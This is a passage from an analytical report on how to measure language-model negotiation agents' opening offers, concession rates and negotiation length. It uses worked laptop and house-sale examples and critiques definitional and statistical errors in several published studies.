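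The paper's published "anchor" figures may not be typical opening offers. Language models repeated the house negotiation in which the seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's $235,000. In free conversation, the anchor for every model acting as buyer is $225,000, the same as the seller's limit, while the anchor is $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers. If these were typical first offers, human buyers would have started by offering more than human sellers were asking, leaving little to haggle over. The paper uses the same symbol for the anchor and for the centre of a curve fitted to all of an agent's offers, and the figures make more sense as that centre.

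The paper also calls the models' $225,000 a failure to assert value. An offer can be weak compared with the most extreme one available and still demand the entire surplus, as $225,000 would if it were a first offer. Its distance would be 1 zone width, compared with only 0.45 for the human buyers' $230,500.

A different scale works even when there is no zone. Zhang and colleagues set a public minimum and maximum price for each negotiation. To generate the scripted side's first offer, they place it part of the way from its reservation price to the public limit that favours it. The same calculation can score an agent's opening:

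- for a seller, (ask − *s*) / (maximum price − *s*)
- for a buyer, (*b* − bid) / (*b* − minimum price)

The buyer's and seller's versions both run from 0, when the opening offer equals the agent's own limit, to 1, when it equals the public limit. If the minimum price is zero, the buyer's version equals the reservation ratio. With a maximum price of $2,000, the laptop seller scores 0.45 in the sale and 0.22 in the failed talks, so the measure can be used whether or not the agents reach a deal.

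The drawback of this scale is that the evaluator chooses the public limits. Raising the maximum from $2,000 to $5,000 would cut the first of those scores from 0.45 to 0.12 even if the seller made the same offer. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their artificial prices with Amazon data, the public price range became much wider relative to the zone, so scores would not have been comparable between the two versions.

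A scripted counterpart that opens by a fixed rule can reveal its limit. If a scripted seller always opened 60 percent of the way from its limit to a maximum of $2,000, a buyer that worked out the rule could calculate the limit from the first offer. An ask of $1,560 could come only from a limit of $900. To prevent this, the researchers draw the starting fraction at random between 20 and 80 percent, then adjust it for how urgent and how aggressive the scripted side is supposed to be. The evaluator logs the fraction, but the agent never sees it.

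### Labels that mislead

Readers need to check the formula to know what "aggressiveness" means and even which direction the scale runs. In Bergemann and colleagues' paper, higher values of both buyer measures are labeled more aggressive in the table of definitions, but lower values are labeled more aggressive in the caption of an appendix chart showing the same measures.

If the laptop buyer had bid $700 instead of $950, its gap closure would have risen from 0.32 to 0.50 and its reservation ratio from 0.21 to 0.42. A lower bid is more aggressive, so the table is right that higher values mean a more aggressive offer. The caption's wording would suit a chart of the bid divided by the ask, which falls as the bid falls. A quick test of the formula on an invented example catches this kind of error before it reverses a ranking.

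In other work the word refers to something else entirely. Chatterjee, Miller and Parepally (2024), in *AgreeMate*, define aggressiveness as

|accepted price − listing price| / listing price

If the seller's first offer serves as the listing price, the laptop sale scores 350 / 1,400 = 0.25. The formula resembles gap closure, but it uses the final price instead of the buyer's first bid. The score therefore depends on every concession after that bid, and it describes the whole negotiation rather than either agent. A buyer that opened at $1,050 and got that price would score the same 0.25 as the buyer in the transcript, which opened at $950 and then raised its bid by $100.

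The formula also ignores the direction of the difference, so a buyer that paid $1,750 for a laptop listed at $1,400 would score 0.25 as well. Talks that fail get no score. The same paper uses "aggressive" for one of the personalities it assigns to its agents, so an "aggressive" buyer in its results is one that was instructed to have that personality, whatever it offered.

### Openings without deals, and deals without a buyer's opening

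An advantage of opening measures is that they can be calculated even when talks end without a deal. The seller opening ratio and the reservation ratio both have values for the failed laptop talks, but surplus share is undefined. The tournament researchers could have calculated both ratios for all 600 listings, including the 200 with no zone of possible agreement.

An evaluator who counts only completed deals loses this advantage and may also bias the result. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), more aggressive first offers made disagreement more likely. Where that holds, aggressive openings will be overrepresented among the excluded negotiations. Suppose a seller opens at 1.5 times its limit in half its negotiations and 3 times its limit in the other half, and closes 95 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second. Its average opening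 is 2.25 times its limit, but the average over completed deals is 2.14, and would be lower still if more of the aggressive openings had failed.

*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* compares the two methods only on tasks where both reached agreement in all three attempts. This restriction is necessary for comparing agreed prices, but it leaves out usable data on opening offers.

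Opening bids are also missing from some negotiations, because a buyer that accepts the first ask or walks away from it never makes a bid. If a buyer accepts reasonable asks and counters only unreasonable ones, its average gap closure will cover only the negotiations with unreasonable asks, making the buyer look tougher than it is.

Reporting the fractions of first asks that the buyer accepted, rejected outright and countered, and then averaging only the bids from the third group, is clearer than treating an immediate acceptance as a bid equal to the ask. When the second laptop seller opened at $1,050 and the buyer accepted, the latter method would give a gap closure of 0 and, if the buyer had the same $1,200 limit, a reservation ratio of 0.13. Mixing these values with real bids makes the average hard to interpret.

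### Which measure to report

For buyers, gap closure and the reservation ratio are most useful when reported together for each seller. If, as asks rise, a buyer's gap closure stays the same and its reservation ratio falls, it is probably basing its bids on the ask, like the 65 percent buyer. If its reservation ratio stays the same and its gap closure rises, it is probably working from its own limit. An average of either measure alone would hide this difference, which matters when the buyer will face sellers who ask for more.

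Reports of sellers' opening ratios should also give the score of a seller that simply asks the reference price, calculated from the same items and limits. Without this baseline, readers can't tell an ambitious seller from one whose assigned limit was very low.

| Question | Measure to report | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| How far above its minimum does a seller open? | Seller opening ratio | Compare only sellers with the same items and limits |
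| How hard does a buyer push back on a price? | Gap closure | The seller opens, and all buyers face the same asks |
| How much room does a buyer keep for itself? | Reservation ratio | Compare only buyers with the same limits |
| Did the opening fall outside the zone? | Distance in zone widths | A zone exists; use the median |
| Who opened more aggressively, the buyer or the seller? | Distance in zone widths | A zone exists; note who moved first |
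| Is the opening high or low for the market? | First offer / reference price | Both agents could see the reference price |
| How bold are openings when no deal is possible? | Seller opening ratio or reservation ratio | Report separately from feasible cases |

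## Measuring how fast an agent concedes

An agent's room to concede is the gap between its opening offer and its limit. In the laptop sale, the seller opened at $1,400 with a limit of $900, which left $500 to concede. Concession measures describe how quickly an agent uses up that room. Some score each step separately, while others reduce the whole path of offers to a total or a curve.

### The concession fraction

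Bergemann and colleagues divide each move by the distance that separated the agent from its limit just before the move. If *p* is the agent's current offer and *p′* its next one:

- seller's concession fraction = (*p* − *p′*) / (*p* − *s*)
- buyer's concession fraction = (*p′* − *p*) / (*b* − *p*)

The two formulas mirror each other because a seller concedes by lowering its price and a buyer by raising its price. A repeated offer scores 0, a move straight to the limit scores 1, and a retreat scores below 0.

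| Step in the laptop sale | Move | Room before the move | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's second offer | $1,400 to $1,150 | $500 | 0.50 |
| Buyer's second offer | $950 to $1,050 | $250 | 0.40 |
| Seller's acceptance, if counted | $1,150 to $1,050 | $250 | 0.40 |

The seller scores 0.50 on its offers alone. Counting its acceptance as a move adds a step of 0.40 and lowers its mean to 0.45, which halves the gap between it and the buyer. Reporting acceptances separately avoids mixing two kinds of decision, since the counterpart chose the price that the agent accepts.

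A larger fraction means a softer agent. If the seller had dropped to $950 instead of $1,150, it would have scored 0.90. In their table of definitions, however, Bergemann and colleagues write that higher values "indicate aggressive bargaining", which would rank the agents backwards. In their heatmap caption they correctly equate higher values with faster concessions, and in discussing the results they also treat a high rate as accommodating. The wording in the table is probably a slip, since the rows just above it define the opening measures, for which higher values do mean more aggressive bargaining.

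The fraction depends on both the limit that the evaluator assigned and the opening offer. With a limit of $600, the same cut from $1,400 to $1,150 would score 250 / 800 = 0.31. A seller with a limit of $900 that opened at $2,000 and then dropped to $1,150 would score 850 / 1,100 = 0.77, although its second offer is the same as the laptop seller's. A seller can therefore get a high concession rate by opening boldly and then returning to an ordinary price. Among the tournament's sellers, o3 had both the boldest opening and the highest concession rate, so its rate may partly reflect its opening.

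### Dollar pace and fractional pace

An agent that gives up the same fraction *c* at every step keeps 1 − *c* of its room each time. After *t* steps, the share of the initial distance that remains is

(1 − *c*)^*t*

At *c* = 0.5, the laptop seller would ask $1,400, $1,150, $1,025 and $962.50, approaching $900 without ever reaching it. To give up at least 90 percent of its room, an agent needs 4 steps at *c* = 0.5, 5 at 0.4 and 11 at 0.2.

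A constant fraction thus produces shrinking dollar cuts. Equal dollar cuts produce rising fractions:

| Seller's offer | Cut from previous offer | Room before the cut | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | – | – | – |
| $1,300 | $100 | $500 | 0.20 |
| $1,200 | $100 | $400 | 0.25 |
| $1,100 | $100 | $300 | 0.33 |

The seller concedes a steady $100 a step, but each step is a larger share of what it has left to give before it reaches its limit. An evaluator who knows the limit can calculate that share, while the buyer doesn't know it and can react only to the dollar amounts.

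The difference matters for checking whether an agent follows instructions. The tournament's prompt included advice to taper concessions as a signal that the agent was near its limit. Dollar steps are the right test of whether an agent followed that advice, because a seller that cuts its price by $100, then $90, then $81 is tapering even though its fractions rise from 0.20 to 0.23 to 0.26.

### Averaging the steps

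The usual summary is the mean of an agent's fractions. An alternative is the geometric rate, the constant fraction that would have taken the agent from its first offer to its last in the same number of steps *n*:

geometric rate = 1 − (final distance / initial distance)^(1/*n*)

The geometric rate and the mean are close when the steps are similar. For the laptop seller, counting its acceptance, 30 percent of the room remains after two steps, so the geometric rate is 1 − √0.30 = 0.452, against a mean of 0.450. The two measures differ more when the steps are uneven. A seller that repeats $1,400 and then drops to $950 concedes 0 and then 0.90 of its remaining room. Its mean is also 0.45, but it has given up 90 percent of its room instead of 70 percent, and its geometric rate is 0.68. The geometric rate is never lower than the mean as long as the agent stays within its limit.

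The geometric rate also has a weakness, because a single move to the limit makes it 1, even after five refusals to move. Neither average depends on the order of the steps. A seller that drops to $950 at once and then holds firm gets the same two scores as the seller that held firm first, although a buyer would experience them very differently.

The mean also depends on when the talks stop. The seller that cuts $100 each time scores 0.20 if the buyer accepts its second offer, 0.26 if the buyer accepts its fourth, and 0.46 if the price falls all the way to $900. The seller follows the same plan in each case, so the difference comes from the buyer.

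The average concession across several negotiations also depends on how they are combined. Suppose an agent makes one step of 0.80 in one negotiation and four steps of 0.20 in another. Averaging each negotiation first and then averaging the results gives 0.50, while pooling all five steps gives 0.32. Bergemann and colleagues' definition, a fraction "conceded per round", fits either method, so a report should name the one it uses.

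### Where the fraction breaks down

When an offer is close to the limit, the formula divides by a very small number. A seller with a $900 limit that moves from $905 to $901 scores 0.80, more than the laptop seller scored for cutting $250. If the seller repeats an offer of exactly $900, the score is 0 / 0, which is undefined. One remedy is to divide every move by the initial room instead of the remaining room. The $4 cut then scores 0.008, and the laptop seller's two moves score 0.50 and 0.20, which add up to the 70 percent of its initial room that it gave up.

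The fraction's sign reverses once an offer is past the agent's limit. Bergemann and colleagues use the sign to check whether agents respect their limits, but this check is unreliable. The step that first crosses the limit has a positive sign, while an ordinary retreat within the limit has a negative one. A seller with a $900 limit that has fallen to $850 and climbs back to $880 scores (−30) / (−50) = 0.60, as if it were conceding. Comparing each offer directly with the limit avoids all three errors.

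Most negotiations in the tournament were also too short for the mean to describe a pattern, with models averaging between 5.7 and 7.1 rounds. If each round is one side's turn and the buyer accepts on the sixth, the seller has made three offers and the buyer two, which gives two fractions for the seller and one for the buyer. Averaging over up to 2,000 such negotiations gives a stable figure for the typical step, but it can't show whether an agent tends to concede early or late.

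Listing the room left after each offer is more informative for short talks. The laptop seller had 100 percent of its room left at its opening, 50 percent after its second offer and 30 percent when it accepted. Medians of these figures over many negotiations, reported with the number still running at each point, show when concessions happen, which an average does not.

### The missing failures

Bergemann and colleagues compute the concession fraction for valid deals only, which creates the same kind of bias as averaging opening offers over completed deals. Suppose a seller concedes 0.10 a step in half its talks and 0.50 in the other half, and closes 60 percent of the firm talks and 95 percent of the soft ones. Its average concession is 0.30 over all talks but 0.35 over deals. The seller looks softer than it is, and an evaluator can't see how many deals it lost by being firm.

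Excluding failed talks causes limited bias when nearly all talks succeed. On listings where a deal was possible, the lowest deal rate in the tournament was 86.4 percent, for a buyer with an average concession fraction of 0.67. If that buyer had averaged only 0.20 in its failed talks, its overall average would have been 0.61, still well above the other buyers' published averages. The exclusion has a larger effect on the 200 listings with no zone of possible agreement, because it removes every negotiation that correctly ended without a deal. Those negotiations could show how far an agent moves when no concession can produce a worthwhile deal.

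The formula doesn't require this restriction. Evaluators need only two offers from an agent and that agent's own limit to compute a concession fraction, so they can include negotiations with no deal or no zone and report successes and failures separately. The fraction is undefined for an agent that makes only one offer, as both sides did in the failed laptop talks, or as a seller does when the buyer accepts the first price.

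### Curves that concede by the clock

Designers of earlier bargaining programs had to write the rule for how an agent conceded. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes three families of rules. Time-dependent rules concede as a deadline approaches, resource-dependent rules concede as another resource shrinks, such as the pool of other possible partners, and imitative rules copy the counterpart's moves. An agent can mix several rules and change their weights during the negotiation.

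The time-dependent rules became a standard vocabulary for concession. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, give the main formula, in which the agent's position within its price range at time *t* is

*κ* + (1 − *κ*) × (*t* / *T*)^(1/*β*)

A value of 0 is the best price in the range for the agent, and 1 is its limit. *T* is the deadline, *κ* sets the opening offer and *β* controls when the agent concedes. At the deadline the formula always gives 1, so the agent offers its limit. If *κ* is 0 and the laptop seller's range runs from $1,400 down to $900, the offers are as follows.

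| Share of time used | *β* = 0.2 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,400 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| 25% | $1,400 | $1,275 | $1,150 |
| 50% | $1,384 | $1,150 | $1,046 |
| 75% | $1,281 | $1,025 | $967 |
| 100% | $900 | $900 | $900 |

An agent with *β* below 1 holds out and concedes late, a style known as "Boulware", while an agent with *β* above 1 concedes early and is called a "Conceder". At *β* = 1, the agent concedes in equal dollar steps. The formula also has an exponential version, in which an agent with a small *β* waits even longer before conceding.

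An evaluator can estimate *β* from an agent's offers, but the estimate depends on the assumed deadline. The laptop seller had given up half its room by turn 3. If turn 1 is time zero and turn 10 is the deadline, as in the tournament, *β* is about 2.2 and the seller is a Conceder. If the seller's offers were based on a deadline of turn 5, *β* is exactly 1. With a deadline of turn 4, *β* is about 0.6 and the same seller is Boulware. A program's designer knows which deadline the program uses, but a language model's offers may not depend on the round limit at all.

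Concession speed is also hard to interpret when an agent imitates its opponent. In an example from Sierra and colleagues, a client that can pay up to £20 offers £10, and a server (the agent selling the service) with a minimum of £17 asks £25. The client then raises its offer by £2, and the server copies the £2 and asks £23, a concession fraction of 2 / 8 = 0.25. If the client had moved by £4, the server would have copied that too, and its fraction would have been 0.50. The server follows the same rule in both cases, so a curve of its concessions over time would reflect the client's pace more than its own.

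### Classifying agents by their largest concession

In *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) accounted for the counterpart by testing each agent against two fixed opponents. The Hardliner demanded its best outcome throughout, while Conceder Linear lowered its demands at a constant rate until the deadline.

Their "concession rate" differs from the concession fraction. It is the distance from an agent's ideal outcome to the least favourable outcome it ever proposed, divided by the distance from that ideal to the counterpart's ideal. A score of 0 means the agent never asked for less than its ideal, and 1 means it conceded completely. They designed it this way partly so that it would work even when the agents reach no deal.

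The researchers ran 13 programs, including all seven entrants in the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in two negotiations that each covered several issues. Six of the programs show how the method works.

| Program | Rate against Conceder Linear | Rate against Hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| Boulware (*β* = 0.2) | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Conceder Linear (*β* = 1) | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Conceder (*β* = 2) | 0.63 | 1.00 |
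| Simple Nice Tit for Tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Agent K (competition winner) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Hardliner | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Telling these agents apart takes both opponents. Boulware and Agent K look like the same kind of negotiator against the conceding opponent, but against the Hardliner, Boulware gave up everything and Agent K very little. The Hardliner alone would not separate the three time-dependent programs, because all of them conceded everything to it by the deadline, whether they had conceded early or late.

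Baarslag and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups based on the two scores. Competitors concede little to either opponent, and Conceders concede to both. Matchers, such as Tit for Tat, concede only to an opponent that concedes. Inverters, such as Boulware, exploit a conceding opponent but concede to a hard one. They acknowledge that the boundaries between the groups are arbitrary, so the pair of scores is more useful than the label.

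When applied to a price, the measure mixes concessions with the opening offer. Suppose the laptop seller's ideal price is $2,000 and an offer at its limit of $900 scores 1. Its opening offer of $1,400 would already score 600 / 1,100 = 0.55, before it had conceded anything. Its second offer, $1,150, would raise the score to 0.77. The measure also uses only the lowest offer, so the score would stay at 0.77 even if the seller then went back up to $1,250.

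### Total movement and labelled steps

Some studies of language models use "concession" to mean how far an agent's demand has moved in total from its opening demand. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave agents different personalities and had them play a buyer seeking a refund. The buyer first demanded a 100 percent refund, and its concession at any point was 100 percent minus its current demand. Plotting the concession at each turn gives a concession curve.

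This measure needs no private limit, so it works on transcripts where nobody recorded one. But it can't distinguish an agent with plenty of room from one that has almost none. The three approaches give very different numbers for the laptop seller's single cut of $250:

| Meaning of "concession" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining room given up in the step | 250 / 500 | 0.50 |
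| Total movement as a share of the opening price | 250 / 1,400 | 0.18 |
| Distance of lowest offer from an ideal price of $2,000 | 850 / 1,100 | 0.77 |

Another option is to label each step instead of measuring its size. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, sort moves into six types according to whether they help or hurt each side. When price is the only issue, a change that helps one side hurts the other, so in practice three types remain. A concession helps the counterpart, a selfish move helps the agent, and a silent move changes nothing. A seller that asks $1,400, $1,150, $1,150 and $1,250 makes a concession, then a silent move, then a selfish one. Counting the moves of each type requires no division and shows retreats and refusals that an average would obscure.

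Li and colleagues feed these labels and the value of every offer to each side into a neural network that predicts which of ten known programs produced the sequence. Their agent always plays the same tit-for-tat strategy while it observes, so that differences between sequences come from the other program. The method needs labelled examples of every strategy, which don't exist for a language model, and a model may not follow the same strategy from one negotiation to the next.

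### An S-shaped curve for language models

The most ambitious attempt to describe the whole path of a language model's offers is that of Shah and colleagues. They object that a time-dependent curve with a single exponent can bend only one way. It can't represent an agent that holds firm, then moves quickly, then holds firm again. They therefore fit an S-shaped curve, the hyperbolic tangent, to each side's offers:

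offer at turn *x* = *d* + *B* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The parameter *d* is the centre of the curve, and *B* is half the total movement. The paper writes *B* as *b*, but this report uses *b* for the buyer's limit. The pace *a* controls how abruptly the movement happens, and *c* shifts it earlier or later.

From the fitted curve they calculate two measures. Burstiness is the pace multiplied by *B*, after rescaling each so that the lowest value among all the fitted negotiations becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It is meant to capture the peak speed of concession. The Concession-Rigidity Index is

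1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

where *T* is the number of turns in the negotiation. The term 1.32 / |*a*| is the length of the stretch in which the offers move fastest. An index near 1 means a brief burst of movement in otherwise firm talks, and an index near 0 means steady movement throughout.

Shah and colleagues appear to reverse the labels when they describe the older curves. They write the time-dependent formula with an exponent of 1/*e* and call an agent with *e* below 1 a conceder. But an agent with *e* = 0.2 has covered only 3 percent of its range at the halfway point, so it concedes late. Baarslag and colleagues use *e* = 0.2 for their Boulware program. *Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) uses an equivalent formula and also labels values below 1 Boulware. The error doesn't affect the S-curve results, but anyone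 who copied the labels would confuse tough agents with soft ones.

The experiment used the house negotiation, with its zone of $225,000 to $235,000. Each of four OpenAI models negotiated against itself 100 times in free conversation, and the researchers compared these negotiations with recordings of people negotiating. The figures are medians.

| Negotiators | Buyer burstiness | Buyer rigidity | Seller burstiness | Seller rigidity | Price |
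|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.47 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

The models resemble people in burstiness and rigidity when selling, but score much lower on both when buying. None of these scores changed by more than 0.07 when the negotiators could exchange only numbers.

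Shah and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the strategy behind each message. Anchoring followed by gradual concession was the most common strategy for GPT-4.1-nano, at 50 percent, compared with 18 percent for people, who relied more on listening and asking questions. They conclude that models lack the flexibility of human negotiators and that better models do not negotiate better. The second conclusion is too broad, since all four models were small and inexpensive, and none was the strongest OpenAI had at the time.

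### Can a handful of offers support the curve?

The curve has four parameters, but the average lengths of the talks ranged from only 4.8 to 6.2 turns. Each side therefore made about three offers if a turn is one side's move, which is fewer than the number of parameters, or five or six if a turn is a pair of moves, which is only one or two more.

With three points, the curve isn't determined at all. The laptop seller's prices were $1,400 at turn 1, $1,150 at turn 3 and, counting its acceptance, $1,050 at turn 5. An S-curve passes exactly through all three for any pace above about 0.23. Three of these perfect fits are very different:

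| Pace *a* | Centre *d* | Total movement 2*B* | Rigidity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $1,734 | $1,465 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | $1,305 | $549 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | $1,232 | $369 | 0.74 |

The same evidence could therefore describe a seller that is almost completely flexible or one that is fairly rigid. The software's answer depends on the starting values for its search. Taking the median of 100 negotiations doesn't solve this, and a narrow spread in the estimates may only mean that every search started from the same values. Shah and colleagues also describe the two ends of the curve as matching the agent's reservation price, but the fitting procedure doesn't enforce this. The lower ends of these three curves lie between $1,002 and $1,047, well above the seller's limit of $900.

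The human figures are also in doubt. Shah and colleagues report an average of 5.1 turns for people who could exchange only numbers, but in the original house experiment, people in that condition made about 29 offers per negotiation, including repeats. The two studies must have counted differently or used different subsets of the data. If the human curves were fitted to many more offers than the models' curves, the fitting may explain part of the gap between people and models.

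### Three definitions of rigidity

Shah and colleagues define rigidity in three ways that don't agree:

- The main formula subtracts the share of the talks taken up by the fastest movement, using the constant 1.32.
- An appendix introduces a second index, which subtracts the share of time in which the agent moves at or above some fraction of its peak speed, for example 10 percent.
- The results section describes rigidity as the fraction of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats an offer.

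The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Human buyers score 0.64 on the main formula, which implies that |*a*| × *T* is about 3.67. A curve with that value, centred in the middle of the talks, scores only 0.01 on the appendix's index with its 10 percent threshold. GPT-4.1-mini's buyer gets about the same score on the main formula, where it counts as the least rigid of all.

The constant in the main formula is also inconsistent with its derivation. Shah and colleagues say that the fast stretch ends where the speed has fallen to half its peak. For this curve, that condition gives a length of 1.76 / |*a*|, but the formula uses 1.32 / |*a*|, which is the distance between the two points where the curve bends most sharply. Using 1.76 would lower the human buyers' index from 0.64 to 0.52 and GPT-4.1-mini's to about −0.32, which is outside the index's intended range of 0 to 1. Even with 1.32,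 the index is negative whenever |*a*| × *T* is below 1.32.

Total movement, *B*, does not affect the appendix's index, contrary to the appendix's claim that larger movement lowers it. The speed at any moment and the peak speed are both proportional to *B*, and the index uses only their ratio, so *B* cancels out. Both indices measure only the timing of an agent's concessions, so an agent that gives up $100 in a quick burst and one that gives up $10,000 with the same timing are equally rigid by either formula.

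This explains why GPT-4.1-mini's buyer had near-zero rigidity, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a sign of over-compliance. But the median price was $225,000, the seller's limit, so in the typical deal the buyer kept the entire surplus. The centre of its fitted curve was also $225,000. A buyer that offers $225,000 and never moves produces a flat line, which a curve of any pace can fit when *B* is zero. If the fitting software returns a slow pace, the most stubborn buyer possible gets the lowest rigidity score. Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues call the same model's buyers rigid because of their burstiness and, two sentences later, "fully flexible" because of their rigidity index.

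Burstiness rescales every value against the lowest and highest in the sample, so one extreme fit changes every agent's score, and scores from two studies aren't comparable. The agent with the slowest pace in the sample always scores 0, however much it concedes. Multiplying the original pace by *B* would give the peak speed in dollars per turn, which is easier to interpret.

### Changing the balance of power

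Shah and colleagues then tested whether models adjust when one side is in a stronger position. They wrote six scenarios that varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. For example, a strong seller had other interested buyers and no hurry, while a weak buyer had a growing family and no other house under consideration. One version of the prompts also gave the agents details of the house and nearby sales. The median prices for that version follow, in thousands of dollars.

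| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one. For three models, both got the same price, and for o4-mini the weak seller got $8,700 more. Only GPT-4.1-mini responded to the buyer's position in the expected direction. The prices are even more uniform than the paper's text suggests. According to the text, GPT-4.1-nano reached $235,000 in four scenarios and GPT-4o-mini reached $225,000 in three, but the published medians show five and six scenarios, respectively.

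This is the best evidence in the study because it relies on agreed prices rather than fitted curves. But the prompts partly explain the low prices. They gave both the strong and the weak buyer a target price of $225,000, so a buyer that held out for it in either scenario was following its instructions.

The concession measures are harder to interpret. With the house details, GPT-4.1-nano's rigidity was 0.71 when it was strong and 0.54 when it was weak, which Shah and colleagues regard as a sensible response to its position. Without the details the pattern reversed, to 0.24 when strong and 0.74 when weak. Its burstiness as a buyer moved the same way, from 0.26 to 0.73, but a faster fitted pace raises both measures, so one doesn't confirm the other. The dollar steps and the room left after each offer would show whether the weaker buyer had given more away or had only moved more suddenly.

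## Counting rounds, and what the count says about patience

Rounds to termination, the number of rounds until the talks end, is the easiest of the four measures to compute because it needs no prices or private limits. Bergemann and colleagues report its average as "temporal patience" and interpret it as an agent's willingness to keep talking instead of stopping too early. A high count alone doesn't establish that willingness, because talks can also run long when the counterpart is stubborn or the offers are bad.

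### Three endings

The round count does not show whether a negotiation ended in a deal, a walk-away or a stop at the round limit, which was 10 in the tournament. Both laptop transcripts last five rounds by the paper's numbering, although the first ends in a sale and the second in a walk-away.

This makes it hard to interpret the lowest average in the tournament, 5.72 rounds for Gemini 2.5 Flash as buyer. Bergemann and colleagues attribute it to impatience. But this buyer also had the lowest deal rate, 86.4 percent, and by the paper's definition the average includes the 13.6 percent of talks that failed. If all of those failed in round 2, the earliest a buyer can leave, its completed deals took 6.3 rounds on average. If they all ran to the limit, its completed deals took 5.0. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 as buyer gives a range of 5.8 to 6.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore have closed its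 deals much faster than GPT-4.1, or at about the same speed.

The software running a negotiation can also end it. When Bergemann and colleagues used their simulator to train smaller models, some negotiations grew too long for the model's memory, and the software then quit on the model's behalf. This happened in about 3.2 percent of negotiations early in training. Given the paper's estimates of how much text each round adds, a typical negotiation would pass the memory limit at about round 10. These exits need a separate label because they look like walk-aways in a log, although no agent chose to leave.

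### What the average hides

Suppose one pair of agents reaches a deal at turn 3 in half its negotiations and reaches the 10-turn limit without a deal in the other half. A second pair always reaches a deal, half the time at turn 6 and half the time at turn 7. Both pairs average 6.5 turns, but none of the first pair's negotiations ended near that average, and half of them failed.

The difference is obvious from the number of talks still open after each turn, here out of 100.

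| After turn | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 |
| 7 | 50 | 0 |
| 9 | 50 | 0 |

Statisticians call a plot of these numbers a survival curve. The curve shows when talks end and also gives their average length. Adding up the fraction of talks still open at the start of each of the 10 turns gives an average of 6.5 turns for each pair.

A curve of the negotiations still open at each turn doesn't show how the others ended, so it needs running totals of deals and walk-aways beside it. The next table gives these counts for 100 invented negotiations with a limit of 10 turns.

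| After turn | Deals so far | Walk-aways so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 92 |
| 4 | 30 | 8 | 62 |
| 6 | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| 8 | 70 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 78 | 14 | 8 (stopped by the limit) |

Of the 28 talks open after turn 6, 10 closed in the next two turns. Of the 16 open after turn 8, 8 closed in the last two. This late rise in the closing rate may mean the agents were reacting to the deadline.

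Statisticians call the eight talks that reached the limit censored, because they would have lasted longer than 10 turns but we don't know how much longer. Recording their length as 10 makes the average too low, and leaving them out makes it lower still, because they are the longest talks. The median avoids this problem whenever more than half the talks end before the limit. In the example, it falls at turn 5 or 6, however long the last eight would have taken. An average is also acceptable if the report labels it as an average up to turn 10.

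Treating the turn limit as censoring does not show how the agents would bargain without a limit. Agents that know the limit can plan around it, so a curve from talks capped at 10 turns is a poor guide to talks capped at 20.

Walk-aways need different treatment from censored talks, because a buyer that has quit will not buy, whereas talks stopped by the limit might still have produced a deal. An analyst who treats the 14 walk-aways in the example as censored assumes they would have closed at the same rate as the talks that continued. The standard calculation on these two-turn intervals then gives a deal rate of 89 percent by turn 10, when the true figure is 78 percent.

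### One count for two agents

Each side makes its own opening offer and concessions, but both share one count of rounds. The tournament's averages illustrate this problem.

| Model | Rounds as buyer | Rounds as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.07 | 7.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.65 | 5.98 |
| o3 | 6.50 | 6.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.07 | 6.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.72 | 6.02 |
| Average | 6.40 | 6.40 |

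The two columns have the same average because they cover the same 25 pairings, grouped by buyer in one column and by seller in the other. Each round therefore counts toward the patience of both the buyer and the seller. Talks involving Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted about a round longer than those involving GPT-4.1, whichever role the model played, but the table doesn't show which side prolonged them.

Swapping which model buys and which sells can change the number of rounds. Liang and Xu count an offer and the answer to it as one round. In their experiments, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max averaged 4.70 rounds when Gemini was the seller and 2.35 when Qwen was. A fixed level of patience in each model would not explain this twofold difference.

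Liang and Xu do sometimes credit the count to one side. They report that GPT-5.2 holds out 0.43 rounds longer as a seller than the weaker GPT-5-mini does, and they connect this to its higher profits. But their comparison changes the buyer as well as the seller, since each model sells to the other. Their other results allow a comparison with the buyer held fixed:

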